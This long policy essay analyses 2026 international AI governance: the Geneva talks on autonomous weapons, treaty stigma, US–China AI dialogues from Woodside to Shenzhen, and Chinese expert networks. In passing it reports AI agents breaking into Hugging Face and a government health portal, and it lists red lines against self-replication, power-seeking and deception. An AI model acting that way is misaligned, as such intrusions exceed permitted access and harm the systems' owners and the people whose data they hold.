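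The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, arguing that existing law was sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. Britain, Germany and France suggested leaving open whether the result would be binding.

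At UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to letting observers speak, including campaign groups and the European Union. After arguing over a few words through the final night, governments agreed on 21 November that an expert group would spend two years developing an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). In the same week, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions.

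A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the Geneva outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). That seems fair, since the United States did not get its five years and a binding protocol remains possible. But under the consensus rule, any member can still refuse one in 2028. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

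Campaigners could take the issue outside the convention, as Canada did with landmines. The ICRC has already urged governments to find a way to act on the October vote. Leaving the convention would produce a stronger text sooner. But *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021) reports that, after an earlier deadlock, diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if only countries that made no such weapons joined it. That warning would have been partly wrong about landmines, because many countries that used or exported them signed the treaty.

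### Does stigma bind outsiders?

According to the stigma argument, a treaty can change the behaviour of governments that never sign it. Once most countries treat a weapon as illegitimate, a government that uses it loses goodwill, allied armies may refuse to take part, and banks and manufacturers start to avoid the business. Companies can be more sensitive to stigma than governments. Although the United States had not joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, partly because the political climate had made it hard to get sales approved. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stockpile to Ukraine.

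Stigma thus seems to work when governments lose little by obeying it. Landmines and cluster bombs were useful but replaceable, and governments went back to them when they feared losing a war. Frontier AI, by contrast, makes money in peacetime, and campaigners have no victims to photograph, at least until something goes wrong.

A few holdouts also matter more for AI than for CFCs or landmines. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) separates global problems that depend on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the weakest link. CFCs are the first kind, since a country that stays outside adds only its own emissions. Landmines are similar, because each mine not laid is one fewer that can kill someone. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, AI is closer to the second kind.

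Partial restraint could still be worth having, depending on who ignores the stigma. Suppose 20 developers each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If stigma leads 18 of them to stop, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

But the most careful developers would probably stop first. If the two holdouts were reckless, each carrying a 10% risk, stigma would lower the total risk only from about 32% to 19%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The holdouts might also take more risks once they had the market to themselves, or move more slowly because they had fewer rivals.

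A campaign could slow some of the leading AI developers without a treaty, because they can lose customers and staff over a controversy. Keeping them slow would be harder if a rival kept going. More than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland gave notice that it was leaving the landmine treaty, and it could buy mines when it needed them. By contrast, a government that had stopped training frontier AI under a treaty might believe it had only months to catch up, so it would have reason to prepare to leave before anyone else had cheated.

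## What has moved the US–China talks on AI since 2023?

Since November 2023 the leaders of the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to set up a channel for AI incidents. A few officials prepared these steps, mostly in private. The talks stalled in 2024 and restarted in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that alarmed both governments. Neither government has agreed to slow its AI development.

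| Meeting | Result on AI | Who led for the United States | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | A promise of government talks | White House | Repair of relations after a bad year |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | White House and State Department | The promise made at Woodside |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | White House | Joe Biden's last meeting with Xi |
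| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | White House and Treasury | Trump's state visit, weeks after Mythos |
| Washington, September 2026 | A named dialogue and a channel for incidents | Officials alongside the trade talks | Xi's return visit |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by the American account | Trump, with Bessent announcing the result | A summit of Pacific economies |

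### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Relations had been poor since February, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, had prepared the meeting in several rounds of private talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and Wang seemed serious about setting up a hotline for AI emergencies.

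Public worry about AI grew in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training. Two weeks before the Woodside meeting, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, which China attended. This may have helped put AI on the agenda at Woodside, but the two presidents promised only talks, not a halt. Their governments described the promise in similar terms.

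American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back. Sullivan later said that Beijing naturally suspects a trap whenever Washington proposes to limit a capability.

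Washington had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. A week before the talks, the Commerce Department revoked licences to sell chips to the Chinese technology company Huawei, and on the day of the talks Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said its delegation had objected firmly to American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

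American participants disagree about whether the Chinese officials meant what they said. Sullivan thinks China's leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building a system that matches humans at everything, so extreme risks seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China is so uninterested in such a system or so unaware of the risks. He points out that its leading developers have complained of lacking the computing power to keep up. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegation may have understood the American argument and decided that a limit would lock in an American lead.

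In Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command systems, since software could still analyse warnings or recommend a strike as long as a person made the decision. It also required little change from either government, because the United States had adopted a similar policy on its own in 2022 and China was not known to want machines that could launch nuclear weapons by themselves.

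Even so, agreement on any nuclear question was an achievement, because four months earlier China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year trade truce but nothing on AI. The Trump administration's view of AI talks changed in the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals at Mythos, an Anthropic AI model, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Mythos was very good at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic had withheld it from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it.

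The change seems to have come from a small group. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told the newspaper there was still "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Most policymakers saw AI as a winner-take-all race. Nothing in the officials' account suggests that they were responding to voters.

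The two governments described the result differently. Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (groups such as criminals and terrorists). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue and should promote "the development and governance of AI", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Guo's goal is broader than Bessent's and could include helping China's AI industry grow.

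Beijing did not always confirm American statements about what Xi accepted. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), the White House claimed that the leaders shared the goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, but Chinese statements did not affirm this. They also did not affirm an American claim about Iran. Beijing may have preferred not to publicise a concession, so these discrepancies don't prove that the Americans invented anything. They are still a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one government has described.

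Relations outside the summit were much less friendly. Before it, Washington had imposed sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and refineries, and Trump's science adviser had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested keeping chip exports out of the AI dialogue, so that officials could in effect avoid a repeat of Geneva and discuss shared problems such as youth employment in a better atmosphere.

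### Washington and the incident channel

The two governments took four months to turn the promise made in Beijing into something more definite. In July, Reuters reported plans for the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, with frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection expected to lead the agenda. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. If Chinese leaders shared this belief, they had less reason to concede anything.

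Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in New York shortly before the summit, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Combining the subjects gave AI officials regular access to the people with the most influence over the relationship. It also made it easier for either side to exchange a promise on AI for something else, which Sun had hoped to avoid.

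Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI agreement alongside the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, which includes at least 10 million tonnes of coal exports to China in each of the next two years.

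The two governments' written accounts of the AI agreement largely matched this time, but they used different names for the technology. The White House described a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, the term it now uses for AI, and said the leaders had agreed on that term, CBS News reported. Xinhua kept to "AI" and said the dialogue would cover benefits as well as risks. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. This was a polite objection to chip controls.

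Specialists who spoke to VOA disagreed about what the incident channel would be for. Paul Triolo, the consultant, thought it would probably cover AI agents that entered websites or other systems in either country without permission. In July agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, expected the channel to be used only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would distinguish accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks.

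A low threshold would oblige American officials to tell Beijing about embarrassing failures at American companies, and perhaps to reveal how a system got in. With a high threshold, neither side would use the channel until serious harm had occurred. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

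Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. His first sentence covered "any" military decision, but he then ruled out launching a "major military operation" without human involvement. An autonomous drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle would break the first rule but probably not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the administration has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

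The Chinese account was more general. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to Centrum.cz, the foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. In Geneva two and a half years earlier, Chinese officials had treated loss of control as almost theoretical, so Xi's words mark a change in what Beijing will say. They don't commit China's armed forces to anything. The change began before Mythos existed, as Chinese officials were already writing about loss of control in 2025.

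If Bessent reported the Shenzhen conversation accurately, it extended the principle agreed in Lima from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. This extension is less firmly established than the Lima agreement because only one government has confirmed it. China's abstention in October's UN vote on autonomous weapons and US opposition to a binding treaty suggest that neither government wanted to turn the principle into law.

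Officials were also supposed to hold the next round of the AI dialogue in November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before he left that the two sides would continue it in Shenzhen by discussing how to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents. Reports of the leaders' meeting give no results from such a round.

### Protest at the summits

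There was little public pressure on these talks, and protests held around the same time were mostly about other issues or addressed to other officials. Thousands of people demonstrated in San Francisco during the week of the Woodside meeting, mainly about Tibet, Xinjiang, trade and the war in Gaza. On 13 May 2024, the day before the Geneva talks, PauseAI supporters protested in several countries, but they were addressing ministers who would soon attend an AI summit in Seoul. During the 2024 summit in Lima, transport workers and shopkeepers went on strike because gangs were extorting them.

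The clearest message to Trump and Xi came from the protesters outside OpenAI's office on 14 November 2026. Five days later, the two leaders met in Shenzhen, more than 11,000 kilometres away, and discussed who should control military AI. Nobody has produced evidence that either of them knew about the protest.

Press accounts of the two summits in China mention no protest about AI, and a legal one would have been almost impossible. China's 1989 law on demonstrations requires police permission and bans gatherings within 10 to 300 metres of places where state guests are staying, unless the government approves. Trump did see a crowd at the airport, where young people welcomed him in an official ceremony, and he praised "the thousands of people" in a television interview.

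In Washington, campaigners can get a permit to demonstrate near the White House, but no AI protests appear in the main reports of the September summit. Though a small protest could easily have gone unreported during a state visit, the lack of coverage suggests that reporters did not think AI protests influenced the result.

### Why did the talks restart?

Mythos is the best explanation for the timing of the AI dialogue. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, they were friendly and bargaining over trade, but they agreed nothing on AI. Seven months later they were still on those terms, and they agreed to start a dialogue. The obvious difference was that an American company had built Mythos, which could be used as a cyberweapon, and officials named it as the reason.

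The comparison is imperfect because a state visit lasts days and the leaders need results to announce, whereas the Busan meeting lasted less than two hours. Mythos may also have worried the two governments for different reasons. Washington feared that hackers would get such models. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which suggests a fear of falling behind. A government that feared falling behind would have reason to talk, but it would want to talk about chips.

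The leaders agreed to the dialogue in May, before the agents escaped into real systems, so those incidents can't explain it. They could explain why the two sides added an incident channel in September, since the Hugging Face incident gave negotiators a concrete case to discuss. But Xi had seemed interested in a hotline in 2023, and the White House was already seeking a channel before Trump went to Beijing, so the incidents probably made an existing idea more urgent.

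Biden and Xi reached the Lima agreement without much personal rapport, so rapport cannot have been essential, though it may have protected the talks from disputes. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An understanding that depends on two men is a weak basis for limits on AI that would have to last for decades, and Trump leaves office in January 2029.

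Trade gives both governments a reason to keep meeting. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue is an easy way to do this, because Washington may hesitate to announce restrictions while it is asking for cooperation. In earlier negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing claimed to be behind the United States and won larger concessions. Washington came to believe that the resulting agreements on trade and cybersecurity had put American companies at a disadvantage.

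The talks have so far failed to prevent new restrictions, which weakens this explanation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department limited China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Beijing may have judged that it would lose more by walking out, with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each country still unfinished.

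Public pressure would most plausibly have worked through American domestic politics. In September, when more than three quarters of Americans wanted AI development paused or slowed, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 3 November his party lost control of Congress. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

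The dialogue and the incident channel both came before the election, so they are not evidence that it softened Trump's position. Trump has said he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" and that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Wu Xinbo, the Fudan dean, saw no change in Trump's basic approach to China. The election, perhaps together with warnings from AI workers and company leaders that autumn, may have made it more useful for Trump to sound careful about AI, but nothing he agreed to in Shenzhen required a concession to voters.

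The clearest demand from Congress came after the summit, when Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was sharing an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of losing control to much more capable systems. Because an elected politician was citing an industry insider, elite persuasion and public pressure were hard to separate in this case.

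Mythos therefore seems to have restarted the talks, and the agent incidents probably shaped what the negotiators discussed. Trade and the leaders' friendship gave them regular occasions to meet. There is little evidence that either public pressure or argument had a direct effect. American officials explained their fears to Chinese officials in Geneva and made no progress, and it took a working system to get the governments talking again.

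### What evidence would settle it?

Diplomatic records would settle some of this, but governments rarely release them for decades. Future events could help sooner.

- If officials' memoirs or leaked drafts show that AI was on the Beijing agenda before they learned about Mythos, the case for Mythos becomes much weaker.
- The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the AI dialogue continues, trade was not the main motive. China's suspension of arms control talks in 2024 shows what the opposite result might look like.
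- Another agent might break into a Chinese system, or a Chinese agent into an American one. If the governments then use the channel and tighten its rules, incidents matter more than the record so far can show.
- If Trump supports binding safety rules in the new Congress, domestic opinion becomes a better explanation of his talk of guardrails. If he uses the phrase only when discussing Xi, diplomacy explains it better.
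- A new American president would test whether the talks can survive without the friendship.

None of these tests can fully separate the explanations, since a breakdown in trade might, for example, coincide with a new incident. How campaigners should spend their time depends on which explanation is right. If incidents drive the talks, campaigners should have a proposal ready before the next incident. If Trump responds to voters, campaigners should concentrate on Congress and the next presidential candidates. If trade is the main motive, neither approach would help much, and the best hope would be to make an AI limit part of a larger deal.

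### How far the talks can go

The agreements reached so far required little of either government. None limits the training of AI systems, provides for inspections or sets a penalty for violations. The two governments have also kept competing. On 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

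Bessent argued that competition had "nothing to do with" the agreement on human involvement in military operations. That is reasonable for a rule about who gives the order, because a country can build the most capable system and still leave that decision to a person. His argument would not hold for a limit on training, which would directly restrain the race he wants to win.

Christopher McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that both countries would see a limit as a loss, because the United States is ahead and expects to win, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire supports tight controls on chip sales to China, so he may be more inclined than others to doubt that talks could replace them. Still, the evidence since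 September fits his view. The Shenzhen agreement covered a new subject, but it added no text or definition and required neither side to give anything up.

His argument depends on what both governments currently believe about the race, and Mythos showed how quickly those beliefs can change. Washington went from indifference to seeking an emergency channel within weeks. The same event could equally have led it to end contacts and protect its lead. A much worse incident would put pressure on both governments, but nobody can confidently predict whether they would accept limits or race faster to build defences. Bessent's answer to dangerous Chinese models was already to keep American laboratories at the frontier.

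Some specialists think modest talks are still worth having. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such talks could make later limits easier to negotiate, as the early technical talks on nuclear tests did. They could also become a substitute for limits, with the two governments announcing another dialogue at each summit while AI systems improve.

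Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) in Miami on 14 and 15 December. American planners had stripped down the agenda, and sources described the summit as a backdrop for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). AI is one of the summit's three main subjects, but the emphasis is on innovation, NDTV Profit reported in *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. In early December, the two leaders seemed most likely to take up the unresolved questions of tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and neither government had announced a proposal to limit frontier AI.

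## How much can experts and diplomats achieve by persuasion?

A new AI model restarted the US–China talks on AI, but experts had spent years working out what the two governments might say to each other. They have influenced how Chinese leaders talk about AI and built a body in Beijing that can discuss catastrophic risk with foreign governments. They have not yet persuaded the US or China to give up anything it valued.

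### When do experts move governments?

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of expert influence in his 1992 introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Such a community differs from a lobby, which would keep its policy even if the evidence turned against it.

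Haas thought experts matter most when leaders face a problem they don't understand, often after a shock. Leaders who are unsure what will happen are also unsure what they want, so whoever explains the problem helps decide their goals. If the experts then get jobs in ministries, their view outlasts the shock. If experts in several countries share a view, their governments may enter negotiations with compatible goals.

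Haas found an example of expert persuasion in the Mediterranean, where coastal states agreed in the 1970s to control pollution. Algeria at first saw the plan as a threat to its industrialisation, but both Algeria and Egypt became firm supporters after marine scientists and ecologists gained influence inside their governments. Neither country was a democracy, so this is evidence that persuasion can work without pressure from voters. But treating sewage was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up frontier AI would be, and polluting more would not have given any country power over its neighbours.

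Whaling, which M. J. Peterson covered in the same special issue, turned out differently. For years, the whaling countries ignored whale biologists' recommendations to lower catches. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982, after environmental groups had made whaling unpopular in countries that no longer hunted whales. The Commission's scientists had not recommended a blanket ban. Norway formally objected to the moratorium and still hunts whales commercially.

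It is also hard to tell whether an adviser persuaded a minister or the minister picked someone who already agreed with him. AI scientists disagree about how likely a loss of control is, which makes it easier to find an agreeable adviser. Better evidence of influence would be a government making a sacrifice that it had refused to make before the experts spoke.

### How ideas reach Chinese leaders

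Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has traced how several Chinese AI rules came about. A problem such as a scandal over an app arises, and party ideology limits the possible answers. Academics, journalists and company researchers then debate what to do, often borrowing from debates abroad, before officials write the rule. Sheehan calls this stage of debate the "world of ideas", and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites it as a reason to study what leading Chinese scientists say.

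Companies also join the debate, and not always to promote safety. After a face-swapping app caused alarm in 2019, researchers at Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and regulators used it in the title of their rules.

The best-documented success of China's AI safety experts is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Four people stand out:

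- Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to whom Xi has written a public letter of praise;
- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet;
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs;
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI.

In 2021 a committee that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. In May 2023 several prominent Chinese scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts then wanted China to have its own institute.

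At a Beijing conference in June 2024, comments by Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to support the idea of a national AI safety institute. The next month a party plenum made oversight of AI safety an official goal. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the institute, and some put up websites claiming the title. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched CnAISDA on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between the rivals.

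CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. It does not test models, although some of its members do. Its website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a part in international discussions.

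That counts as persuasion, but it was easy, because the experts offered the government a seat at foreign meetings and asked it for very little. Their ideas also had some effect in China. After AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, an industry alliance under a Chinese ministry drew up a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

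### What the unofficial dialogues do

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known Track 2 meetings on catastrophic risk. Yao convenes them with Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. After the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the participants wrote that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity".

In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. Under these, no AI system should:

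- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- seek undue power;
- give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, signed along with Bengio, Yao, Xue and Zeng. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reported that the signatories compared their effort to the scientific and government contacts that helped avert nuclear war. In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

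The five red lines from the Beijing meeting were not binding. Two years later, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which arguably crossed the red line on cyberattacks. The red lines were still useful, because officials who later wanted to discuss such incidents had a text that leading scientists from both countries had already accepted.

In a quieter dialogue, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each institution has published three reports on terminology. The talks have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. In the English edition, CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao Qian wrote that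 many experts on both sides have similar concerns whatever their politics. But people who volunteer for such meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues.

Nearly five years of these talks did not stop the official meeting in Geneva from failing in 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude from Geneva that each government should send real technical experts along with senior officials. They would keep export controls off the agenda and have the two sides share technical practices rather than negotiate. That would make the meetings easier to hold, but it would also rule out bargaining over a limit on training.

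Experts travelled in both directions before the Beijing summit of May 2026. In April, staff of an American institute spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control, and concluded that there was common ground (Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*). At the end of April, Xue and Zeng joined a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill (Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*). Zeng said there that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. The timing suggests that such visits helped prepare for the talks, but officials named Mythos as the reason for them.

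### What Chinese readers learn from Western writing

Western arguments also reach China without any meeting. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that all predict superintelligent AI within a few years. The results appeared in AI Frontiers as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

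| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The US should keep its lead through a vast government project | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States can deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario in which the US and China race to superintelligence | More than 20 |
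| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

About 85% of the sources took no position on what they described. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a grave danger. A financial news service translated almost all of that essay but left out the paragraph about the party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The original essays were freely available in China, so the fellow thinks that editors probably made these changes themselves, out of caution or because their readers cared more about technology.

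Neutral coverage does not show that readers agreed with the essays, since someone could read a summary of *AI 2027* and conclude that China must hurry. The audience was also small by Chinese standards, probably a little over a million readers for the two most popular essays. State-affiliated bodies took little notice, with one state media outlet covering two of the essays and one state-backed think tank discussing a third. The coverage still matters because it reached many of the people who build AI or advise officials. Chinese experts at a Track 2 meeting will probably already know the basic argument about loss of control.

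The cuts make the warning about AI easier for ordinary readers to accept, because they remove the hostility to China that came with it. But officials and their advisers can read the original, so the people whose consent a treaty needs are the most likely to know that Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips.

### How seriously to take official statements

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) makes the hopeful case with a list of twelve entries. Seven are official. In July 2026, for example, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN wanted mankind to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The other five are about experts or CnAISDA, and Zeng Yi appears in four of them, so the list has fewer independent voices than entries.

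Comparing what experts asked for with what officials later said gives a rough idea of which proposals have got through.

| What experts proposed | Closest official position |
|---|---|
| AI should always stay under human control (Xue's committee, 2021) | Xi used almost the same words in July 2026 |
| Governments should prepare for AI emergencies (Venice, September 2024) | In April 2025 the Politburo called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response |
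| No AI system should cross agreed red lines (Beijing, March 2024) | Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| Developers should pause training (a 2023 open letter that Zeng signed) | The government rejects calls to slow down |

Experts may not be responsible for every match between their language and China's. Chinese law has used the language of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics since at least 2007, so officials could have applied it to AI without drawing on anything from Venice. The phrase about human control is better evidence of expert influence, because it appeared in a text by identifiable experts five years before Xi used it. China has not adopted the idea that would require the greatest sacrifice from it.

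Sceptics have long dismissed such statements. In spring 2023 Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer in China, called a new official guideline "a PR statement" that nobody in the country was discussing (*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*). He argued that regulating AI products doesn't show a willingness to sign a treaty, just as regulating nuclear power stations doesn't show a willingness to disarm. He also doubted that any scientist would tell a friend in the Politburo to consider limits that Americans had proposed while trying to cripple Chinese AI.

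Lao Mein's point about product rules still holds, but his forecast was too gloomy. He saw no Chinese AI safety field and expected none within five years, yet CnAISDA appeared in less than two. A year after his post, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, was already arguing that foreigners underrated Chinese concern (Carnegie Council, *The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024).

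Another objection is that "safety" can mean something different in China. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and to the party it includes political security. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined standards that regulators issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. Developers must maintain at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the Chinese safety commitments helped with the standards. When Colville asked a DeepSeek model and one from the company Zhipu to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, both praised the government's efforts and named no programmes.

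This is a good reason not to read every mention of *anquan* as concern about catastrophe, but it doesn't show that Chinese experts ignore catastrophe. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which Concordia helped to write, requires tests for extremely dangerous capabilities before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A state that already makes companies register models and pass tests could add catastrophic risks to those tests more easily than a state with no such system. The state's tests apply only to public products, though, so they would not cover a model that a company or the army kept to itself.

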